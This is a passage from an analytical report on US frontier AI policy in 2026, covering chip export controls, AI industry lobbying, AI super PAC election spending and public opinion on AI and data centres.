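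Eastland does not mention the fourth bill, the BLADE Act, so it may have dropped out. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, so some details remain uncertain. Lau and colleagues described a November version of AI OVERWATCH as a permanent ban, whereas Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months. In both accounts, the ban covers only chips more powerful than the H200, so it would not by itself cancel the licences that Mast revealed.

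The original AI OVERWATCH bill would have given Congress 30 days to block a licence by joint resolution, a procedure modelled on the review of arms sales. This power was weaker than it sounded, because a president can veto such a resolution, and Congress would then usually need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. In 2019 Congress passed resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. A ban written directly into law avoids this problem.

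The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2 in January, but ten months later it was still not law. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, had endorsed a post attacking it as a limit on Trump's authority. Adding a measure to the annual defence bill gets around both a leader who won't schedule a vote and a president who threatens a veto. The bill authorises military pay and programmes, and Congress has passed a version every year for more than half a century. Members who dislike one clause still vote for the package, and a president who objects has to veto all of it. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

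The same process can remove a provision with little public explanation, because a few negotiators decide what stays when they combine the House and Senate versions. In October 2025 the Senate approved the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators took it out of the defence bill. The proposed ban on state AI laws also failed to get into the bill that autumn.

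Nvidia had less influence a year later. In late October The New York Times reported that American officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation. Investigators were already examining whether Megaspeed had helped get restricted chips into China. The affair gave members a reason to act on bills they had already drafted, and Eastland's sources said the texts changed little. This fits Kingdon's account of a policy window much better than the unfinished safety bills do.

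### Why chipmakers and security officials part ways

Industry and security officials often take the same position on safety rules for different reasons. A developer wants lower costs, a defence buyer wants new models quickly, and Nvidia sells more chips when companies train more models, so each has a reason to oppose a delay without being persuaded by the others.

Export controls divide chipmakers and security officials. Nvidia earns money by selling chips to China, while a security official may see each chip as help for a rival military. Both sides still talk about winning, which in the Townhall article means getting the world to build on American chips. Scott instead wanted the "door" to China shut and locked. American developers can gain from that approach, since it leaves their Chinese competitors short of computing power and might leave more chips for buyers at home.

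The administration has both supported and opposed tighter controls on chip exports to China. It approved the H200 licences and opposed GAIN AI, but it also wrote the remote-access rule and suggested additions to AI OVERWATCH, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Trump has repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips, so Congress was partly turning his stated policy into law. His ties to Nvidia remained close. After Huang resigned in November, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board to reinstate him, which it did within 11 days.

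The December hearings were partly about whether the Commerce Department had been too lenient. Its agents had investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The Justice Department then took over the case. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

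### Testing a security claim

The evidence behind a security claim deserves more trust when someone independent can check it. On 17 March Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to the model after the Pentagon installed it, and a week later Michael left his claim out of his next statement. Nvidia's assurances about smuggling also held up poorly. Huang said in November 2025 that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Its top lawyer had put Megaspeed on a list of barred customers five months earlier, although Huang says he learned of this only later (Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). In December he conceded under oath that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

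Officials sometimes have good reasons for secrecy, as with the NSA's classified benchmark for frontier models. A judge or a committee with security clearance can still examine such evidence. Developers who say that safety rules help China have no similar reason to withhold their evidence, because they could publish what they spend on compliance and how many days it has delayed each model.

The next step is to compare the measure with the threat. Tracking a chip's location is a sensible response to smuggling, but it doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting the same chip in Malaysia, so the remote-access rule is also needed. The chip industry called mandatory tracking untested and possibly infeasible, yet three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to use software that can track its processors. Hegseth's ban on contractors was a poor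 fit for its supposed threat because it would have stopped a company that makes army boots from using Claude in its accounts department. Keeping Claude out of weapons systems would have dealt with the worry about refusals.

It also helps to ask who makes money if people believe the claim. Nvidia gains from the argument that exports strengthen America, and American developers may gain from the argument that exports weaken it. The government also has a stake, because it would collect $5.5 billion if the 880,000 chips sold for $25,000 each and the 25% fee applied to all of them. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. These interests don't prove that a claim is false, but they are a reason to ask for better evidence.

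A claim is more credible when the speaker has something to lose by making it. Anthropic put a $200 million agreement at risk to keep its two restrictions, which suggests it was sincere about them, though a reputation for caution may also attract other customers. Mast released records that embarrassed an administration of his own party. It is hard to see what he stood to gain by warning about the chips, though he could still be wrong about how much harm they would do.

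## Judging what lobbying and election money achieved

Nvidia reported spending more on lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. About two months later, congressional leaders reportedly agreed to tighten limits on chip sales to China. In 2025, Nvidia had spent less but won permission to sell its H200 chips there. The amount a company spends on lobbying or elections is therefore a poor measure of what it gets. Judging the effect of that money requires at least a rough estimate of what would have happened without it.

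### What each channel leaves on the record

Companies try to influence frontier AI rules through at least five channels.

| Channel | What the public can see | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Quarterly spending, lobbyists' names, subjects and bills, and which chambers and agencies they contacted | Which officials they met and what they asked for |
| Written comments to agencies | Usually the full text | Conversations before and after |
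| Expert advice | Testimony at hearings; members of official advisory committees | Private briefings and draft text sent to staff |
| Campaign money | A super PAC's donors and spending | Donors to allied non-profits; private threats and promises |
| Hiring | Job announcements; former government posts of registered lobbyists | What new employees tell their former colleagues |

Lobbying filings omit important facts. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a subject's appearance in a filing doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a particular provision. For example, OpenAI reported lobbying on the oversight of AI safety, but the filing doesn't show whether it wanted stricter or looser oversight. Federal law also generally counts people as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying,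 so a chief executive can phone the president every week without being registered.

Hiring former officials leaves even less evidence of what a company gained. A former official brings an employer contacts and knowledge of how an agency works. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that OpenAI hired another former Trump adviser to lead its global energy policy. The appointment suggests that OpenAI wanted someone who knew the administration, but it doesn't show that the administration did anything for OpenAI in return.

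### Lobbying totals and what they count

The 2025 figures below come mainly from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The 2026 figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

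| Company | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8M | $5.9M |
| Apple | $2.5M | $3.1M |
| Nvidia | $1.9M | $2.15M |
| Anthropic | Just over $1M | $2.11M |
| OpenAI | Under $1M | $1.53M |

Meta's lobbying budget barely grew, and it also covers privacy, content moderation and trade. Spending by Anthropic and OpenAI grew much faster, from a small base. Anthropic spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023, the year it first registered to lobby, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Three years later it spent about 40 times as much. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) gives $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Adding the third quarter brings their totals to about $5.6 million and $3.75 million.

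*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, but the three figures in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using a definition of lobbying from tax law while the other two use the one in the lobbying statute. That makes the companies hard to compare with one another, but it can't explain why adding up the same three filings would give different totals. POGO may also have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported, which a company's own total normally already includes. If so, $5.79 million is the better figure.

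Other counts are much larger because they include more organisations. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence* (2026) found that 11 technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter of 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

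None of these totals covers frontier safety rules alone. Anthropic's 2026 filings also covered children's online safety, Pentagon procurement, AI in health care and who pays for data centres' electricity.

Companies also lobby more when they are in trouble. Anthropic's spending rose in the same quarter that an export control order shut down its models. The order set off a scramble to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A simple comparison of spending with outcomes might therefore make it look as if lobbying causes export controls.

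Nvidia's apparent early success may owe far more to Jensen Huang's personal lobbying for the H200 decision, and his closeness to Trump, than to its registered lobbying budget. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that the company raised that budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, and that recent changes in AI policy matched the interests of the biggest spenders. By the autumn of 2026 the budget was larger still, but the Megaspeed affair had made it embarrassing for members of Congress to side with Nvidia.

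### The two election networks and their donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, then founded Public First to support candidates who favour regulating AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Meta set up a separate super PAC, partly to oppose state rules.

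The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Public First had raised $80 million by September, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. So a handful of rich donors paid for much of both campaigns, as Olson's theory would predict.

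OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are independent of the networks. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of election filings for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money to a non-profit linked to Public First on the condition that it not be spent on elections. This condition matters less than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money to pay for its other campaigns and save more of its remaining donations for elections.

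Neither side is fully transparent. Leading the Future's non-profit arm, Build American AI, can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Public First's side had also received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors. The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI. For example, the AI industry paid for one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies.

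Published spending totals differ by tens of millions of dollars because they are from different dates and cover different things. The table's figures come from the Los Angeles Times, Sledge, a tracker that Stan cites, and NDTV Profit.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Over $37M | June 2026 | Both networks, on congressional races up to then |
| $50.7M | October 2026 | Both networks, on primaries only |
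| $79M | November 2026 | AI super PACs, on 68 House and Senate seats |
| At least $54M and over $63M | November 2026 | Leading the Future and Public First respectively, on the midterms as a whole |

The last two figures add up to $117 million, $38 million more than the tracker found. Part of the gap is money that didn't go directly to congressional races. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and Public First passed $3 million to another committee. Issue advertising and running costs may account for much of the rest. The $63 million figure comes from Public First itself.

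Pledges are also easy to confuse with money received. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million, but its main committee's filing for 2025 showed $50.3 million. It finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

Both networks spent much less than the largest political spenders. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, and Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million. Leading the Future's donors also gave large sums elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts the total political giving of Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. A gift to a party or a president's allies may do more for an AI investor than an advertisement in a House race, but such a gift is harder to connect with AI because the donor may also want many other things.

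### Why 41 wins out of 48 says so little

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published the count, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, ten of whom (59%) won. Leading the Future's higher win rate partly reflects its choice of candidates, because it gave money to many in safe seats, including some with little record on AI.

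Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97% chance of winning before it spent anything, and the other eight each had a 50% chance. On average, about 43 would have won without its help, two more than actually did. These odds are invented, but the example shows that it could have had an 85% success rate even if its spending had no effect. A proper test would compare the results with each candidate's odds before the spending, or with the results of similar candidates who received no money.

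Sledge's analysis found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by 29 October, so little of the money could have changed control of a seat in November. People Sledge interviewed thought the networks had pulled back because the public had turned against the industry. But Leading the Future also had a reason to focus on primaries from the start. It spent $27.38 million on them because it thought it could do more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

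In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that contact from campaigns changes almost nobody's choice of candidate in a general election. Contact can matter more in primaries, because voters can't choose between the candidates by party.

A candidate who wins with a network's help may also vote against its wishes. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later endorsed state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails. He counts as a win in the network's success rate, though he may vote for a law its donors dislike.

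### Alex Bores's defeat

Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, was Leading the Future's first target. The network began attacking him in November 2025 in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan, and by June it had spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two groups' combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

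AI money favoured Bores by almost two to one, so spending totals can't explain why he lost. He also faced a crowded field, and Lasher had worked for Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, noted that Bores was far from leading when the attack began and that the attack helped his campaign. Without it, he might have received less attention, far less help from Public First and fewer votes.

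It is also possible that the advertisements stopped a candidate who would otherwise have overtaken Lasher. The result alone can't show whether they did, but polls comparing voters who saw the advertisements with similar voters who didn't might help.

Leading the Future gained little on policy from Bores's defeat because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Its campaign against Bores also failed to stop the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed about a month after the campaign began. The campaign could have affected her negotiations over the text, but there is no public evidence that it did.

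The victory also created problems for the network. According to NDTV Profit, the win mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. That gift was about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. In October, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

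### South Carolina and the authors of state laws

Leading the Future's most expensive effort in a competitive general election also failed. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Some reports give lower totals. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, for example, mentions $2 million, but that covers only one of the two super PACs.

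Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, so the state's vote swung by more than that in two years. Democrats gained across the country on the same day, which explains most of the swing better than anything either super PAC did. Opponents of the industry can't safely claim that AI money cost Graham the seat without showing that she did worse than Republicans in similar states who had no such help. Two Republican House candidates whom the network supported with more than $500,000 each, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost, but they faced the same national swing.

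Two candidates who had helped write state AI laws won House seats with Public First's help. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. He might well have won without the money, since he had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for almost a decade. The national swing to the Democrats doesn't explain his victory, because the city elects Democrats in any year. Manny Rutinel helped write the Colorado AI law that the state later weakened, and he made that work central to his campaign. The swing was probably enough to elect him, since a Republican had won his district by less than one point in 2024.

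Including Bores, there are two wins and one defeat, far too few to estimate the electoral effect of writing an AI law. The wins show that a legislator can write one and still get to Congress.

The race most likely to have been decided by AI money may be a primary in North Carolina. Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission, against a progressive challenger. NDTV Profit describes her win as narrow, though Miller and colleagues say she "sailed" to victory. If it was narrow, that spending could easily have decided the race and kept in Congress someone who now promises federal transparency and technical standards for AI.

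### How a threat could work without a defeat

A super PAC may influence legislators without changing any election. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, which raised a large fund, attacked opponents of the cryptocurrency industry and rewarded its allies in both parties. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, argued that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety.

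Suppose a legislator thinks that sponsoring a strict AI bill carries a one in ten chance of an $8 million attack, and that such an attack would reduce the chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then reduces the chance of re-election by two percentage points on average. A legislator who cares about AI safety would accept that, but one choosing between several bills might pick another subject. After the network pays for one attack, every legislator who hears about it can make the same calculation.

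If the threat of election spending deters legislators from writing AI bills, it would leave little trace, because legislators don't publish lists of bills they decided not to write. Researchers could compare how often legislators who feared a difficult primary and colleagues who were retiring sponsored AI bills before and after November 2025. A drop only among those who feared a difficult primary would be good evidence of deterrence.

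The public record offers little evidence that election spending had a broad effect. Six months after the attack on Bores began, the Illinois House passed its audit law with no votes against, and that September 107 House Democrats signed their letter demanding votes on AI safeguards. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told NDTV Profit that members would fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. The threat of such spending could still make bills milder without reducing their number, and signing a letter is much less risky than sponsoring a licensing law.

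A network that wants fewer rules also has an easier task than one that wants a new law, because it only has to stop a bill once. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Democrats will have 56, so keeping Senate Republicans together would be enough to block a bill. But Congress had passed no frontier safety law before Leading the Future existed either, so continued deadlock would not prove that the money worked.

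### What researchers have measured

In 2024, before either election network existed, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might capture it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influence over which problems and solutions officials consider), 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned the industry's influence over academic research. The study was useful for deciding what to investigate, but it collected experts' opinions and didn't test whether any company had changed a rule.

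*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) directly examined comments to federal agencies as one channel of influence. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed AI regulations and requests for information from ten agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, mass mailings and unreadable files. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against documents they had labelled by hand.

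For the same length, these comments cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources when they came from governments, universities, civil society groups or trade associations as when they came from businesses. This is the opposite of what would be expected if companies overwhelmed regulators with technical evidence that others can't match. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses, which suggests that companies may leave the legal argument to the associations that represent them.

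Tran and colleagues found that about 56% of the commenters whose self-citation they could measure cited their own organisation's work at least once. Of these commenters, 38 made 55% of the self-citations, and they included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. When businesses cited their own work, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

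The study weakens the idea that companies capture AI rules through public comments alone. However, counting citations could miss the most important information. A developer can tell a regulator something new, such as how its own safety tests failed, without citing anything. The study also didn't measure whether agencies followed the comments.

Research on federal rules in general comes closer to answering that question, but its results conflict. Tran and colleagues summarise work by the political scientist Susan Yackee and others, who found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. A newer study by Love covered 854 rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced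 groups, perhaps to protect themselves in court. A company may therefore get a long reply from an agency without any change to the rule.

An experiment gives clearer evidence that money buys access. In a 2016 study, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. They randomly chose which offices would be told that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to make themselves available to donors than to people described only as constituents. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but it lets a lobbyist explain an amendment that a member might otherwise never hear about.

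Comparing company letters with dated drafts of a bill, as with SB 1047, still gives better evidence of influence on frontier AI laws than any spending total. Researchers could do the same for federal bills if companies published the text they send to congressional offices.

### Companies' knowledge, and money on both sides

A regulator who refused to talk to developers would write worse rules. Dickinson cites fellow legal scholar Gary Marchant's argument that agencies lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies on their own, which is one reason they turn to industry experts. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. In AI, only the developer may know how a safety test works or how long an investigation takes.

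Officials can learn from companies, which is a good reason to listen to them but not to let them advise in private. Officials can ask for the data behind a claim and publish as much of it as security allows. They can also show it to outside researchers, who may know about weaknesses that the company left out. For example, a company that wants a longer reporting deadline could show how long it took to understand its past incidents. Campaign donations don't inform officials, so this defence of lobbying doesn't extend to super PACs.

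Public First outspent Leading the Future, according to the networks' final figures. This also contradicts what Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO in October, that all the money opposed regulation. The figures make it hard to argue that the AI industry acted as one bloc and bought the result it wanted.

Public First's funding doesn't show that the public interest had an equally well-funded advocate, because much of the money came from Anthropic, which may itself gain commercially from stricter rules. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI, so a candidate who wanted to halt frontier development had little reason to expect help from either. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent more than $1 million each against Flint in Montana and Representative Jimmy Gomez in California, both of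 whom lost.

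## Judging what the public wants and how much it counts

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, but few choose a candidate for that reason. In the November 2026 elections, however, voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them directly, and more than half told exit pollsters that the subject weighed heavily in their choice for Congress.

### What majorities say they want

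*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, gives a good measure of the demand for regulation. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,330 adult citizens for the centre between 17 February and 20 March 2026. Of these, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. Majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) chose "too little", as did 43% of the small group who expected AI's effects on the country to be very positive.

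Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found a much smaller gap between the parties, with 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanting more regulation. Wording may explain the difference. Navigator described the purpose of regulation as limiting AI's "potential negative impact on society", which gives people a reason to agree. The Annenberg question also invites people to judge the government's record, and some Republicans may not have wanted to criticise a Republican administration.

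Neither question mentioned frontier models, but the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, did ask about them. According to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68% of the institute's respondents, including 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats, wanted the government to set up a formal review of the most advanced models before developers release them widely. The wording the newspaper quotes includes no mention of cost or delay, so support might fall once opponents raise them.

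People are less sure that the government would regulate well. In a March 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), 44% of respondents trusted the United States at least somewhat to regulate AI effectively, while 47% had little or no trust. In Pew's longer series, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life had already risen from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and it was still 50% in 2025.

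Some specific fears have kept growing. Gallup found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Worry about AI's effect on the environment also rose over the year, according to a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and a University of Chicago energy institute (PBS News, 2026, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*).

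### How a large majority can put little pressure on a legislator

After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, asked voters what had driven their choice. AI came last, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

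Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district and 65% of them, or 195,000, want more regulation of AI. If 1% of all voters put AI first, that is 3,000 people, and most of them probably always support the same party. If one in ten of them would switch to the opponent because their representative blocked an AI bill, the margin would change by 600 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. Few representatives would lose a seat over that, while a company that dislikes the bill will certainly tell them so.

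Even voters who care a great deal about AI have no reason to change their vote over it if they see no difference between the candidates. In Navigator's poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI and 25% trusted Republicans more, while most people trusted neither or didn't know. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight subjects better than President Trump. On AI regulation, 22% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans expected no difference, compared with 7% and 6% on immigration.

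### Why the exit poll and the open questions disagree

NBC's exit poll suggests that AI mattered far more. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters called data centres a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. If 23% of voters in the imaginary district cared that much and one in ten of them switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by 4.6 points, enough to decide a close race.

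News reports differ on what NBC asked. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, while Lau and colleagues and the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describe the question as covering AI and data centres. The difference matters because someone who voted against a data centre that would drain the local reservoir was not necessarily voting for safety tests on frontier models.

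CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though "not the most crucial issue". American networks have long shared exit polls, so this may not be independent confirmation.

Voters asked to pick one top issue most often chose the economy. *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters — but Democrats aren't popular either* (2026), from the conservative outlet The Blaze, reports that 39% of voters in CNN's exit poll chose the economy, 32% democracy, 14% immigration, 8% health care, 4% foreign policy and 3% crime. Those figures add up to 100%, so CNN probably did not offer AI as an answer. The Associated Press also found the economy first and democracy second (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Before the election, the economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's list (Saad, *The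 Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026).

Gallup also asks every month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Its interviewers offer no list of answers, and people can name more than one problem. Gallup (2026) sorts the answers into categories, of which "Advancement of computers/technology" is the closest to AI.

| Kind of question | Example | Result |
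|---|---|---|
| Rate a named issue | NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 56% call it crucial or major |
| Choose from a list | Cygnal, after the election | 1% choose AI |
| Name any problem | Gallup, monthly, January–July 2026 | Under 0.5% name technology in six months, and 1% in April |

Gallup's categories may hide some worry about AI. Gallup might count someone who answers "AI will take my job" under unemployment. But even if everyone who named jobs, the environment or energy in June had been thinking of AI, they would have added only about 5%. Electricity bills are harder to separate, since people may include them in the cost of living, which 14% named that month. Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, before the warnings from industry insiders in September, so AI may have become more salient by the election.

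The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters an open-ended question in May. Voters in both parties ranked the economy first and the Iran war and foreign policy second. Republicans ranked immigration third, while Democrats ranked politics third.

Asking voters about one named issue can overstate its importance, because the question brings the issue to mind and doesn't make them weigh it against others. The same person can call data centres, petrol prices and immigration all crucial. An open question can understate an issue's importance, because it captures only what people think of first. An issue that ranks fourth for a voter could still decide between two otherwise acceptable candidates. The share of voters whose choice depended on AI was probably well above 1% and well below 56%, but neither kind of question can narrow that range much.

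### The vote against data centres

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot contests on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Mills reports that they approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of data centres and other projects. More than half of the contests were in Ohio. Other trackers give different totals, partly because they counted at different times.

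Support for these restrictions hardly differed by party, according to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills. But in elections for office, CBS News found that Republicans still voted mainly for Republican candidates, even though most opposed a new data centre in their area. A ballot measure lets people oppose a data centre without voting against their party, whereas a candidate also has positions on other issues.

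Politicians reacted to the backlash before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the centre of AI development. In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new data centre permits, although the campaign group Public Citizen found that some were still going through. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium on construction. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more sceptical of data centres, and he won another term. Neither result shows how the change of position affected the candidate, because Democrats gained almost everywhere that day.

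*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo, is the best attempt to link the backlash to the Democrats' gains. The researchers surveyed 1,000 adults in August, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their community. Among opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

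The link could also run the other way. Trump strongly supported data centres, so people who had come to dislike him may have turned against data centres too. A POLITICO poll from February supports this explanation, since opinion swung when a project was associated with Trump (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What do people know about data centers?*). Surveying the same people before and after they heard about a local project could help separate the two explanations.

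### Which worries a frontier safety law would answer

Opponents of data centres mostly give local reasons. Of the opponents who were asked in the survey to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Polling described by Harvard's Salata Institute (2026) found that support for a nearby data centre depended most on whether people expected it to make their community a better place to live.

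People's worries about AI itself, however, are more about privacy and jobs than electric bills. Climate Power (2026), a climate advocacy group, published surveys in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research questioned 8,559 people online. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 50 percentage points on data privacy and 49 on the number of American jobs, but only 20 on electric bills. The group deserves credit for publishing this result, which makes bills, one of its own campaign themes, look less important than jobs.

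The same surveys asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, and 69% of respondents thought this would be mostly harmful to people, while 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. This is the closest these polls come to measuring concern about catastrophic risk, but it is a poor measure because someone who expects harm may be thinking of unemployment rather than mass casualties.

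| Worry | Evidence of it | Would a frontier safety law help? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or loss of control | 69% expect AI smarter than humans to be mostly harmful | Yes, this is its purpose |
| Jobs | 41% of employed people told Annenberg they were worried about losing work or hours to AI | No |
| Children's safety | A theme for several candidates | Hardly; separate bills cover chatbots for minors |
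| Privacy | Pessimists ahead by 50 points | Only if it also prevents a break-in or theft |
| Electricity bills | Pessimists ahead by 20 points | No |
| A local data centre | 76% of voters oppose one, in NBC's exit poll | No; this is a matter for local planners and state permits |

A legislator can therefore respond to most public anger about AI without voting on frontier models. Limits on data centres, protection for children or help for laid-off workers would each address a more common worry than frontier models. Majorities in both parties also support rules on deepfakes and on AI that makes important decisions in health care or banking, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, based on a July 2025 University of Maryland survey.

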